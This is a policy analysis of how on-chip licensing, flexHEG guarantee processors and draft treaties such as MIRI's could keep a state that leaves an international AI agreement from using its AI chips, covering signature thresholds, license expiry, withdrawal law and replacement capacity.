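A state that stole the authorizer's private key could sign its own licenses without attacking the chips. It could steal the key while still a member, and it would have no reason to reveal the theft by using the key until it had left. The other members could not respond by changing the key, because the chips would still accept signatures made with the old one.

Petrie would limit the damage from a stolen key by using different keys for different batches of chips. With 20 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 5% of the chips. He would also keep the keys in hardware security modules, devices that sign without releasing the key, and restrict physical access to the modules.

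Protecting a key against loss can make theft easier, since a thief could steal any of the backups that Petrie recommends. Dividing the key among several holders would ease this conflict. If any three of five holders could sign together, the system would survive the theft of two shares or the loss of two. A treaty body would also have to plan for a state that left with its share, since it would then need only two more shares to sign.

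### What engineers have built

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have made an accelerator with Petrie's security blocks. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* put hardware off-switches in its "requires R&D" category, which covers mechanisms that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

The closest test may be a Princeton senior thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026). Forzani wrote and verified the circuit-design code for an off-switch on two small GPU designs. The switch accepted genuine commands, rejected repeated ones, and would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area, which makes Petrie's estimate of half a millionth per block more believable. But Forzani's switch acts on a command rather than when a license lapses, and it keeps a secret key on the chip. Verifying design code also does not show how well a manufactured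 chip would withstand attack in a laboratory.

Engineers have made some progress on tamper protection. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, presented at the BSides Las Vegas security conference in August 2025, demonstrated a self-destruct mechanism based on a common detonator. The flexHEG project had shown an early prototype in November 2024, but a later forum post, *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, reported no active flexHEG projects and blamed the high cost of hardware security and the lack of revenue from it.

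Security hardware already on sale gives some reason for caution. In 2025, researchers with physical access defeated several commercial secure-computing systems. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia did not claim its version for GPUs could resist sophisticated physical tampering. These failures do not apply directly to Petrie's main blocks, because the commercial products protect secrets inside the chip and the blocks have none.

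The blocks would also require cooperation from the companies that design accelerators. Nvidia opposes such switches on principle, according to Reber's statement on the company's blog, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*.

### How soon locked chips could replace older ones

Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add built-in security hardware to all the leading accelerator designs. Older chips would remain useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of serious work. If manufacturers had started in December 2026, chips without locks would have stopped being useful for frontier development between mid-2030 and late 2034.

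Locked chips could make up half of a country's computing power much sooner if its stock was growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the stock at the end of that year was less than a year old. If that growth continued and every new chip had a lock, locked chips would provide half of all computing power after about eight months and nine-tenths after about two years.

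That speed depends on yearly additions continuing to grow. If the world kept adding the same amount each year as in 2025, and no old chips wore out, the locked share would take 18 months to reach half and 13 and a half years to reach nine-tenths. Growth remains fast for now. Epoch AI reports that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, with weak signs of a slowdown. A country that had trouble buying new accelerators would replace its old ones more slowly than the world average.

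*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns of a transition in which older chips keep running for years with few or no guarantees. When a state leaves a treaty, the number of these chips matters more than their share of its stock. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of the world's frontier AI chips to China. If China bought ten million locked chips, the older ones would be only a tenth of its stock, but more than a million of them would keep working after an exit until they wore out.

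## Chip rules that expire unless member states renew them

Petrie worked out how a chip could check a license, but wrote much less about which governments should control the signing. The flexHEG proposal covers that question in more detail. Several states would jointly sign the rules on one another's AI chips, and the rules would expire every few months unless the states renewed them. The proposal does not describe a withdrawal procedure, so much of what follows about exit is an inference from the scheme. Relying on a simple lapse would be a problem, because if the other members can let the rules on a departing state's chips expire, they can do the same to a member that has done nothing wrong.

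David Dalrymple came up with the idea and developed it with James Petrie, Onni Aarne and Nora Ammann. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) described an early version. A three-part report followed in April 2025 for ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. The part on treaties, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), contains most of the material on signing and expiry.

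### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

The second processor in a flexHEG device, the *guarantee processor*, sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can inspect the data and instructions going in and out. If the rules cap the size of a training run, the guarantee processor counts the computation that has gone into a model and blocks any step that would exceed the cap. Large training runs use thousands of chips, so their guarantee processors also pass signed records to one another and keep a joint count.

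If someone breaks into the enclosure, a tamper mechanism wipes the private key that the device uses to sign claims about its own use, and it can also permanently disable the AI chip. Only disabling the chip would restrain a state that had left the treaty, since that state would no longer have to prove how it used its chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* separates the tamper mechanism from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. The other members could therefore let the licenses on a departing state's chips lapse, but they could not destroy the chips remotely.

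In *flexHEG*, a talk on the design, Dalrymple (2025) divided control of the device between its owner and the governing authority. The owner can trust that nobody will secretly read or alter its data. The authority decides which computations may run, but only through policies it has disclosed, and it has no secret way to shut an owner down. A license that lapses when a state leaves the treaty would fit that principle if the treaty announced the lapse in advance.

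### Leaving would not free the chips

States could use flexHEG devices only to check one another's behavior, but what Aarne and Petrie call a ruleset-based agreement matters more for exit. Under such an agreement, the chips themselves block whatever the members have forbidden. Aarne and Petrie say one of its main advantages is that a state cannot suddenly abandon it, because no state can rewrite the rules alone. If the rules forbade training runs above a certain size and a government announced that it was leaving, its chips would still block those runs an hour later.

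This control over the chips does not depend on a lapse, because even if the departing state could renew its rules forever, it would be renewing the same restrictions. When Petrie's licenses expire, a chip cannot be used at all, whereas flexHEG rules block only the forbidden uses. Blocking those uses might be enough for members who mainly fear one enormous training run.

Rules get weaker with time. A cap on computation limits AI capabilities less as researchers learn to train better models with fewer operations. Expiry is meant to solve this, because an owner who refuses new rules eventually loses the use of the chips.

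The claim about sudden abandonment also has limits. Aarne and Petrie add that a state that can make its own chips could leave gradually by making some without the mechanism, though they think this would give the others a chance to react. The claim also depends on the enclosure and the software staying secure. A state might secretly find a flaw that quickly freed a very large number of devices, then withhold its signature from any change to the rules, leaving it the only state without restrictions. Aarne and Petrie concede that even the possibility of this could make ruleset-based agreements unacceptable to many key states.

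The rules would still restrict the remaining members' chips. If changing the rules required every signatory's approval, these members could not loosen their restrictions to catch up unless the departing state agreed.

### How the rules expire

The basic configuration that Aarne and Petrie propose works like this:

- A small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign any change to the rules. The manufacturer puts their public keys into each guarantee processor during assembly.
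- Each update states its own lifetime, for example three months, and a clock in the device measures it.
- If the approvers can't agree on a new update, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.
- If nobody extends it, the device locks or falls back to a baseline ruleset.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the companion part on engineering, includes a short program for counting the signatures. The program first computes a digest of the update, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. It then skips signatures from anyone not on the approved list and repeat signatures from the same signer, and checks the rest against the stored public keys. It accepts the update once it has found *k* valid signatures from the *n* approvers. Different kinds of update could need different values of *k*, and an update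 could change the list of approvers itself.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that the rules last about a month in the first versions, so that owners install corrections quickly, and longer once the software is stable. Dalrymple would allow policy updates perhaps every ten minutes, in case of an AI emergency. If the rules also expired that often, a departing state's chip licenses would lapse almost at once, but so would those of any member whose connection failed.

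If the rules lasted three months, a departing state could use its chips for up to three months after the last signature, perhaps long enough for a leading training run if the old rules allowed one. A fixed expiry date would stop the state from saving copies of an update for later use, as with firmware licenses.

Forced expiry creates a hostage problem. If extending the rules required every approver's signature, as changing them does, one failed negotiation would lock every member's chips, and any approver could demand concessions as the deadline approached. Aarne and Petrie worry most about an approver that has already unlocked its own chips and then refuses to sign for anyone else's. They would therefore require fewer signatures to extend the old rules than to change them. The number required for an extension determines what happens when an approver leaves.

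### One departure under different signature thresholds

If there are three approvers, A, B and C, and A leaves the treaty, its chips won't necessarily lapse. In the basic configuration, an extension prolongs an update, and every chip running that update will accept it. If B and C extended the rules for their own chips, A could copy the file and load it onto its chips too. For only A's chips to lapse, extensions would have to name particular chips or countries. Aarne and Petrie describe operating licenses for individual devices as an optional addition. The example below assumes extensions of that sort and lets each state's signature count toward its own renewal.

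If one signature is enough, state A renews the licenses on its own chips and they don't lapse. The old rules still apply to those chips, but A can keep using the chips for everything the rules permit.

If two signatures are necessary, A loses its chips only if B and C both refuse to sign, so a friendly relationship with either state would be enough to keep A's chips running. The same rule lets any two approvers disable the third's chips while it is still a loyal member. A and B could have done this to C a year earlier, for instance over a trade dispute.

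If all three states must sign each license renewal, either B or C can stop A's chips by refusing to sign, but A can stop theirs in the same way.

The table adds a smaller member, D, which holds no key and relies on the approvers for its renewals.

| Signatures needed for an extension | When A's chips lapse after it leaves | Who can stop a loyal approver | When D's chips lapse after it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
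| One | Never, because A signs for itself | Nobody | If A, B and C all refuse |
| Two | If B and C both refuse | The other two together | If any two approvers refuse |
| Three | If B or C refuses | Either of the other two | If any one approver refuses |

The pattern holds for larger groups. With *n* approvers and *k* signatures required, a departing approver's chips lapse when at least *n* − *k* + 1 of the others refuse to sign. The same number of refusals can stop a loyal approver's chips. With five approvers, that means three refusals if the threshold is three, and two if it is four. With a threshold of four, the departing state's refusal counts as one of the two, so one more would stop any loyal member's chips.

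A state's chips can therefore lapse on exit only if other states have the power to switch them off, and those states also have that power before it leaves. The guarantee processor can count signatures, but it cannot check whether a refusal followed a withdrawal or an ordinary dispute. A could in principle sign a withdrawal notice that allowed the others to refuse, but it would have no reason to load that notice onto its own chips. Barring states from signing for themselves does not help either. If A needed one signature from another state, its chips would still lapse only when B and C both refused, as in the two-signature case.

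After A left, the other members' chips would still accept its signature. Under the two-signature rule, B and C could renew each other's chips without A, but if they later disagreed, either could ask A for the missing signature. B and C would want to remove A's key from the list, but under the basic configuration that rule change needs A's consent. Dalrymple suggests that a quorum should be able to change the quorum. If two of the three members could do that, B and C could remove A's key from their own chips after A left, but they could also vote to remove it while A was still a member.

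Aarne and Petrie also consider giving states different numbers of votes. If a change needed seven of ten votes, a state would need four to block it alone (they put the figure at *n* − *k*, or three, which is one too few). They expect any major state to negotiate for a blocking share, since the others could otherwise combine to throttle the chips or models it mainly uses. They think some might accept less if each was unsure whether it would one day be the state the others needed to restrain.

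D has no signature, so it can neither renew its own licenses nor block anyone else's, and the remaining states can stop its chips without risking their own. The lapse would be most dependable against countries with the least influence over AI, though a small country that hosted very large data centers would be a serious exception. States without a signature would also have the least reason to join. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a bloc of them act as one approver. They also suggest that a license from any one of several major states could suffice, so that all of those states would have to agree before anyone's chips stopped. That would protect D from bullying, but it would also let D leave the treaty safely as long as one of those states kept licensing its chips.

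### Signing two sets of rules in secret

A low threshold also lets an approver extend old rules in secret. Suppose new evidence of danger persuades A, B and C to sign stricter rules, while one signature is still enough to extend the old ones. A could sign the new rules publicly, then privately extend the old ones in a few of its data centers, where the chips can't detect that a newer version exists. A state that planned to leave could build up a reserve of loosely restricted chips this way while still appearing to comply.

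Raising the threshold makes this harder but brings back the hostage problem. The members could instead require each chip to report which version it is running, but a government might move some chips to a secret data center and claim they were lost in transit. Petrie and Aarne describe licenses that specify the lowest version number a chip may run. If B had to sign A's licenses, B could insist on the new version, but the minimum wouldn't protect B if A could write its own licenses.

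Aarne and Petrie also propose keeping each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor, which would number everything it signed and block conflicting signatures. They leave the details to later research. The idea looks weak against a state that is leaving the treaty, because A would have to break into only the device that holds its own key. That key would still give A only one signature, so the weakness would matter most where one signature is enough.

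Extensions also need a maximum length. The basic configuration does not set one, so an approver that could extend the rules alone might sign a ten-year extension. If two signatures are required, A could get a long extension from a friendly B before announcing its exit. The members could prevent this by writing a maximum length into the firmware from the start.

### Giving every bloc a veto

Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the hostage problem. If every major bloc could veto license renewals, each could disable much of the others' AI computing power, and AI development would continue only while all of them consented. Some people would consider that reasonable for a technology that might endanger everyone. Aarne and Petrie do not expect anyone to use the veto regularly. A state falling behind would hold it as leverage, to make the leader slow down or share its technology. They compare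 this to a milder form of the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's most dangerous AI projects.

If all three states must sign each renewal and A leaves the treaty, either B or C can stop A's chips, and A can stop theirs. How far this deters A depends on what each side would lose. Suppose A had one million licensed chips, and B and C had ten million between them. In a complete shutdown, B and C would lose ten times as many chips as A, and if A also had a large stock of unlicensed chips, it might end up better off relative to them. The veto would therefore be a much stronger deterrent to a state that relied on licensed chips than to one that still had plenty of older, unlicensed ones.

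A veto could also cover only new types of training run or large new deployments, which would leave ordinary services unaffected. Aarne and Petrie think this version would be harder to implement.

### What a chip could do after its rules expired

A lapse would be less severe if chips had a baseline ruleset, a permanently approved version of the rules with a few simple restrictions that owners could always return to. Petrie and colleagues included one in 2024 so that approvers could not use compulsory updates to impose ever more intrusive rules. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights.

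*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a baseline could allow any computation on a small cluster whose outside connection is too slow for it to work as part of a bigger one. The baseline could also allow workloads that the authorities had signed as safe, such as running a known AI model with its safeguards in place, even on a large cluster. A's hospitals and offices could then keep using approved models after a lapse.

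This might make B and C more willing to refuse a renewal, since refusing would not shut down hospitals. Aarne and Petrie think a generous baseline could even make extensions unnecessary, but they still expect major states to reject any arrangement that could keep them out of frontier AI research indefinitely. The baseline would therefore do more to reassure countries that mostly use AI than those competing to build it, whose participation a treaty would most need.

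A departing state could also do a lot of computing within its baseline. If clusters of 100 chips were exempt, a state with 100,000 chips could form 1,000 of them. It could then run a thousand smaller experiments at once, though it could not easily train one huge model across the clusters. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* warns that developers could partly get around limits on size by training separate networks and combining them into one system, though it says the smaller parts would probably reduce performance. The state could also run approved models at full scale to search for better training methods, and a guarantee processor cannot detect how people use a model's answers.

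Flaws in the baseline would be nearly impossible to correct. Petrie and Aarne point out that nobody could repair a security hole in a permanent fallback without the owner's cooperation, which a state that had just left would be unlikely to give. Choosing how much the baseline should allow is also difficult, because a generous baseline gives up much of the control and a very strict one is almost the same as none. Approved workloads raise a similar problem, since a model that seemed safe when the authorities signed it might turn out to be dangerous years later. Petrie and Aarne consider baselines very hard to build into early versions. The first flexHEG chips might therefore have to lock completely when their rules expired, at a time when states had the least experience of trusting one another with renewals.

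Aarne and Petrie also suggest separating the chips that states use for AI research from those that provide services. The renewal requirement would then apply only to the research chips, and the service chips would run under baseline rules that prevent research. If A had 30,000 research chips and 70,000 service chips, B and C could withhold renewals for the 30,000 and leave the rest running.

That would make a refusal less damaging and so easier to carry out, but research and service may be hard to separate. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, and much of the computation goes into running the model, as it does when the model serves customers. A's service chips could perhaps run the model and pass the results to unlicensed chips, which would do the rest of the training.

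### Trusting a chip that a rival helped to design

The signature thresholds only matter if the guarantee processor follows them. As with Petrie's security blocks, a state might hide a flaw in the design to free its own chips from the rules or stop someone else's from working. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG.

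Publishing the design would let every member search for such flaws. Open projects for security components already exist, including OpenTitan and Caliptra, though Aarne and Petrie say such efforts usually have limited resources. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple recommend an open research program with public backing.

Dalrymple is confident that the software can be secured. He says a project run by DARPA, the American military research agency, showed between 2013 and 2017 that engineers can write programs with no exploitable bugs. He is less sure that anyone can secure the hardware against physical and electromagnetic attacks, which a departing state would be in the best position to carry out.

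Publishing the design of the secure enclosure may help a state that later leaves the treaty, because it would already have the plans. Petrie and Aarne note that makers of secure enclosures commonly keep their methods secret, because attackers have more of an advantage in hardware security than in cryptography.

Very suspicious states might insist on designing the whole system together from the start. Aarne and Petrie think this would make hidden flaws much harder to introduce, because engineers would have to justify every choice to their counterparts from other countries. But a state that later left would again know the system thoroughly, because it had helped build it.

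If the members could not work together that closely, two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for every device. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Neither bloc could then secretly loosen the rules, and countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as they believed the two would not collude.

However, either bloc could stop a device by making its own processor give a wrong answer. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that using several processors may increase the risk of sabotage through a single compromised one. They also describe a version in which three processors decide by majority vote. One bad processor would be outvoted, but two could control the device. This version has the same problem as signatures, because any two of the three makers could stop or free the third's chips.

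Duplication would also cost more. Aarne and Petrie give the example of overhead rising from 5% to 10%, which they think the proposal could survive. They roughly guess that an acceptable cost increase would be 1% or 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% with high-level support, so 10% would probably need political backing.

A more promising way to handle exit is to have each bloc make the enclosures for the other's chips. The departing state's engineers would then face an enclosure designed by a rival with every reason to make it strong. Aarne and Petrie do not think this swap would work for the guarantee processor, because the bloc that made it might be able to restrict the other's chips through a deliberate flaw in the license mechanism.

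### Commitments that free the chips when they end

Open designs and duplicate processors can protect a state from a hidden off switch, but not from an open refusal to renew its licenses. Based partly on a simple model of when states would defect, Aarne and Petrie judge that agreements based on checking behavior would probably be more stable than enforced rules.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also describes *binding commitments*, in which a state voluntarily places rules on its own chips for a fixed period and cannot remove them early. If the state doesn't renew its commitment, the chips keep working without the rules when the period ends, whereas they would stop working if a license lapsed. No other government can therefore switch them off.

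The states would renew their commitments well before they expired. If each commitment lasted a year and states renewed every six months, a missed renewal would give the other members at least six months' warning, during which the departing state's chips would still obey the rules. The hardware would enforce this notice period as long as nobody broke the enclosure. Once the commitment expired, the chips would keep working, and the departing state could use them however it liked.

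Under the proposal, states would take turns committing part of their chip stock at a time, because no state would want to commit all its chips first and then find that the others had backed out.

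## Two draft agreements that deal with a departing state's chips

Two other proposals look more like treaties than flexHEG does, and each supplies part of the withdrawal procedure that flexHEG lacks. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, members could stop chips by withholding their approval, but the proposal does not apply this to a member that leaves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI, has drafted a detailed withdrawal article that would make a departing state give up its AI chips before it left. MIRI's draft does not depend on lapsing licenses, but its notes mention them as an option.

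### Chips in exchange for inspection

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, posted online in July 2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). NPT members may export nuclear material only to states that comply with international safeguards. Under Belfield's agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that a new International AI Agency had found compliant with its safety and security standards. A state that failed could regain access by correcting the problem.

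The agreement would grow out of the American-led export controls on chips. Only a few states would need to take an active part, because the companies that matter most are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Other countries would join mainly to keep buying chips. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies without China, but he argues that the agreement, unlike the export controls, would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips.

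The members' power would come from their control of production. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on a single company, while each product covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This concentration gives the members strong leverage over a country that imports its chips, but it would give them much less over a departing producer. If the Netherlands left, for example, the members would lose ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

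A departing importer would presumably lose its certification and be unable to buy more chips. Belfield thinks this would hurt quickly, because advanced chips go out of date within years or even months and so are hard to stockpile. But if older chips stay useful for roughly three to four years, as Petrie and Aarne estimate, a ban on new sales alone would leave the state plenty of time to use its existing chips.

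The agreement also includes a faster method, which Belfield calls "remote enforcement". A special processor on each chip would need a continuing supply of signed certificates from another party. Without them, the chip would slow down or stop. The certificates would in effect be an operating license, and members could require them for every new chip because they control the factories. Belfield also suggests "multiparty control", in which a large training run could begin only after several parties had approved it cryptographically.

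Belfield applies remote enforcement to diverted chips, which are chips moved to a place or customer the rules do not allow. The members would stop approving a diverted batch, which would make diversion less attractive. The description of the agreement does not cover what would happen to the chips of a member that left. The same processor could stop those chips too, but the justification would be different because the departing state, unlike a smuggler, bought its chips lawfully and is using a right to leave.

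Belfield expects that large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent limits on their access, and that critics would call the scheme unfair, as they do the NPT. An explicit power to stop already-sold chips from running would probably strengthen both objections.

### Giving up the chips before leaving

MIRI published the first draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, in September 2025 on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November. Both drafts would stop states from building AI that surpasses people at all cognitive tasks. In the November version, the United States and China would lead the agreement, and no member could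 train a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model.

The withdrawal terms are nearly the same in both versions. A state may leave on the same grounds as under the NPT, but it must give 12 months' notice instead of three. During those months, it must help the other parties certify that it will be unable to build or run dangerous AI systems after it leaves. It must either send its large groups of AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, to be held under approved control, or permanently disable them under supervision.

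These terms are harsh because a state that left would lose its AI chips altogether, even if it left only to avoid inspections, while members could go on using theirs to run existing models under supervision. In the September version, *Article I* reserves such chips for parties to the treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the duties in the notice period go beyond anything they could readily find in earlier withdrawal clauses. They think barriers to leaving are necessary because one departure could set off a race, and they cite North Korea, which left the NPT and continued its nuclear program despite sanctions.

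Certification would be close to impossible if nobody knew where the chips were. Under the November agreement, each member would have 120 days to gather every group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s into declared, monitored sites. (Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Each member would also submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving any chips would require two weeks' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

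When a state announced it was leaving, inspectors could therefore start from a recent list and check off each chip as it left the country or was destroyed. They would already have cameras or staff at the sites. But to remove the 1.12 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to China within a year, officials would have to process more than 3,000 a day.

This arrangement leaves a gap for small groups of chips. Members may keep groups below the 16-chip limit outside the monitored sites as long as nobody combines them. The duty to remove chips before leaving covers only the larger groups, so a departing state might keep the small ones, and the agreement would no longer forbid it to connect them once it had left. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A thousand groups of 15 could do it in less than a day if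 they worked together efficiently. The drafters don't expect many such chips to exist outside the monitored sites, and the broader duty to certify that the state can't build dangerous AI might allow inspectors to demand them. It would be safer for the withdrawal article to cover them explicitly.

### Why machines that make chips worry the drafters more

Scher and colleagues treat chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips. Members could normally expect approval to sell one another chips, but selling equipment would need the consent of every member of the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, initially made up of the United States and China. The Council would have to consider the risk of the buyer later withdrawing.

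The reason is that AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, whereas a factory can keep making them for much longer. Scher and colleagues are especially concerned that a country might join, build up a chip industry with the other members' help, and then leave. The Council could also limit the world's yearly production of AI chips, so that no member could accumulate enough to build superintelligence sooner after leaving.

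These rules would also help a licensing scheme, because licensing alone cannot stop a state with its own factories from making chips without locks. Scher and colleagues suggest that if countries dismantled both their existing chips and the supply chain, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. Their agreement does not require members to dismantle both, but its withdrawal article would put a departing state in roughly that position.

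### If the departing state refuses

The year of certification depends on the departing government's cooperation. If that government refused to let inspectors remove the chips, it would violate the agreement, because it would remain a member until the notice period ended. The Executive Council could then demand more monitoring, order the state to surrender its hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

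Protective Actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. Any member could take them against any state, member or not, on credible evidence that the state was developing superintelligence or was about to. Except in emergencies, members would first have to try measures such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. A member taking such action would have to explain its purpose publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat had ended. Under the withdrawal article, a former member remains subject to Protective Actions, and cooperating during the notice period helps it avoid them.

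It is less clear what the other members could do about a state that kept its chips and claimed to be running only existing models. Protective Actions require evidence of work toward superintelligence, and refusing to hand over chips might not be enough on its own. Monitoring would make an attack easier because the other members would know where most of the chips were. The drafters present this as an advantage, because a state that expects an attack to succeed may decide not to provoke one. Other governments might see it as a reason not to join.

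According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the Council acts by unanimous consensus, and nothing in the withdrawal article suspends a departing member's vote. If China, a Council member, gave notice of withdrawal, it could presumably block a finding that it had violated the agreement. The United States could still take Protective Actions on its own, subject to later review by the Council. But once China's withdrawal took effect, the United States might be the only Council member left to review those actions.

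### What changed between September and November

The September draft assigns certification to an International Superintelligence Agency, with a conference of all members. In the November draft, a smaller technical body and the members of the Executive Council do this work instead. The notice period, the removal of chips and the threat of Protective Actions are the same in both drafts.

The bigger change for licensing is in the article on monitoring. Article VII of the September version allows monitoring mechanisms on the chips, including ones added later. The November version adds "remote deactivation capabilities", which would let the Executive Council disable chips if it could not verify that their owner was complying. This power is optional, and the technical body would decide whether to use such mechanisms. Deactivation would also require a command, which a departing state might be able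 to block. If the decision needed consensus, the United States or China could veto the deactivation of its own chips.

The notes to the November withdrawal article come closer to the subject. Scher and colleagues list several ways to make withdrawal harder, all of which they leave out of the draft itself:

- American and Chinese officials could install mutual kill switches in each other's data centers, so that either country could permanently shut off the other's chips.
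- Factories could build a lock into every new AI chip that needed continuing approval from several parties. If a state withdrew, the others could stop approving its licenses.
- States could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew.

The second option is the clearest published statement of the idea that a state's chip licenses could lapse when it leaves a treaty. It is only one sentence long and doesn't specify who would sign, how long the licenses would last or what would happen during the notice period. Scher and colleagues explain only that their draft keeps to "minimal deterrence methods". "Minimal" is an odd word for a text that permits airstrikes, but it probably refers to how much new technology each method would need.

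Scher and colleagues estimate that good on-chip mechanisms would take another two to five years to develop, after which manufacturers would need time to produce new chips or modify old ones. The estimate assumes a covertly adversarial setting, so a lock meant to hold after a state openly leaves the treaty would probably take longer.

### Waiting for cooperation or refusing to sign

A departing state's engineers might unlock chips whose licenses have lapsed, whereas certification leaves the state with no large groups of chips to unlock. Certification also works on chips that never had a lock. But a government can stop the process by denying access to its data centers, and a government that is leaving to build forbidden AI has the most reason to do so.

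The licenses can lapse without the departing state's cooperation if enough of the other states stop signing to meet the signature threshold for a refusal. But the chips remain in the country, where the state can keep trying to break the locks, and a lapse does not affect unlicensed chips.

The two methods could therefore support each other. Suppose a state gave 12 months' notice, let inspectors remove a quarter of its chips, and expelled the inspectors after three months. Under MIRI's draft, the other members would have to choose among diplomacy, sanctions and force while the remaining chips kept running. If those chips also needed 30-day licenses and the owner had no spares, the members could refuse the next renewal, and the chips would stop within a month. This response would be stronger than a protest and far less dangerous than an airstrike. The members could make each renewal during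 the notice period depend on the removal staying on schedule.

This combination is an inference from the two drafts, and neither includes it. The departing state could lose the use of its chips well before it formally left, so the notice period would give it less time than it appears to. The other states could reverse a lapse by signing new licenses if the dispute ended, whereas a permanent kill switch would leave both sides with ruined hardware.

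Six of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a way to stop chips, through kill switches, offline licensing or both. The November agreement includes kill switches. Only the work by Scher and Thiergart includes both, and it is closer to a catalog than a draft treaty, listing up to a hundred possible measures. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors. Only the November agreement would gather chips into monitored sites, so inspectors who had to account for a departing state's chips would have a harder start under the other proposals.

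Koopmanschap and Barten examine only whether such measures are technically feasible. They do not assess the legal objections or the effect on a state's sovereignty, which are likely to matter most to a government asked to accept a lock on its own chips.

### Does a former member have a right to keep its chips running?

Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main agreement on how treaties work, releases a withdrawing state from any further duty to carry out the treaty once its withdrawal takes effect. The English wording, printed in East Germany's law gazette, the *Gesetzblatt der DDR* (1987), applies this to relations between that state and each of the other parties. The other parties therefore also seem to be released from their duties to that state under the treaty, including any duty to renew its licenses.

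This favors a lapse over certification. Handing over chips takes action by the departing state, so the treaty has to require it during the notice period, while the state is still bound. A lapse takes no action by the former member, so the others can stop signing licenses after it has left without claiming that it still owes them anything. Leaving the treaty probably also frees the state to try to break the locks, unless it promised not to in a contract or another agreement.

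The former member could reasonably reply that Article 70 also preserves any "right, obligation or legal situation" that the parties created by carrying out the treaty before it ended. If it had bought a million chips as a member, it could argue that it had acquired a right to use them and that the remaining members were now making its property worthless.

The strength of that argument would depend on what the state had bought. If the seller had made clear that each chip needed a monthly license, and that renewals would end on withdrawal, the buyer would never have acquired a right to permanent use. The argument would be stronger for chips that the state already owned and had fitted with locks only because the treaty required it. Those chips worked without permission before the state joined, and the state could argue that its duty to keep them locked ended with its membership.

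Article 70 protects the rights of the parties, which are states, but companies own most large data centers. A cloud company whose chips stopped might have to rely on its sales contract or on some other treaty. The company might also be foreign, perhaps from one of the countries that had refused to sign.

A treaty could settle much of the dispute between governments in advance by stating that licenses end on withdrawal and that buying a chip gives no right to renewals. Article 70 leaves room for such a clause because its rules apply "unless the treaty otherwise provides". A state that had ratified those terms would find it hard to complain when the others followed them. Such a clause is untested for AI chips, and MIRI's notes on withdrawal do not discuss Article 70.

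By accepting the clause, a state would consent to its licenses lapsing only after it withdrew. The clause would not allow the other parties to stop signing licenses on the day the state announced its withdrawal, or to treat an ordinary dispute as a withdrawal. A later government might not feel bound. It could argue that its predecessor accepted the terms only because nobody else sold advanced chips. That argument may be legally weak but politically effective.

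Consent is also a poor basis for attacking a former member. Scher and colleagues justify Protective Actions by the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and argue that this right may have to cover acting before superintelligence exists. Many governments would dispute that. In the annotations to the September draft, its writers admit they are "not well-versed in international law" and leave the final text to experts.

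Whatever those experts decided, a lapse would make a legal dispute more urgent for the departing state than for the other side, because the state's chips would stand idle until the dispute ended. If the state had instead refused to hand over working chips, it could keep using them during the dispute.

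## Whether a state could replace the chips it lost: the case of China

A departing government would care less about a legal dispute over its idle chips if it could soon replace them. China is the hardest case for a licensing treaty, because it makes its own accelerators and no foreign authorizer holds the keys to them. A simple formula gives the time a state would need:

years to recover = computing power lost ÷ computing power of the new unlicensed chips it can add each year

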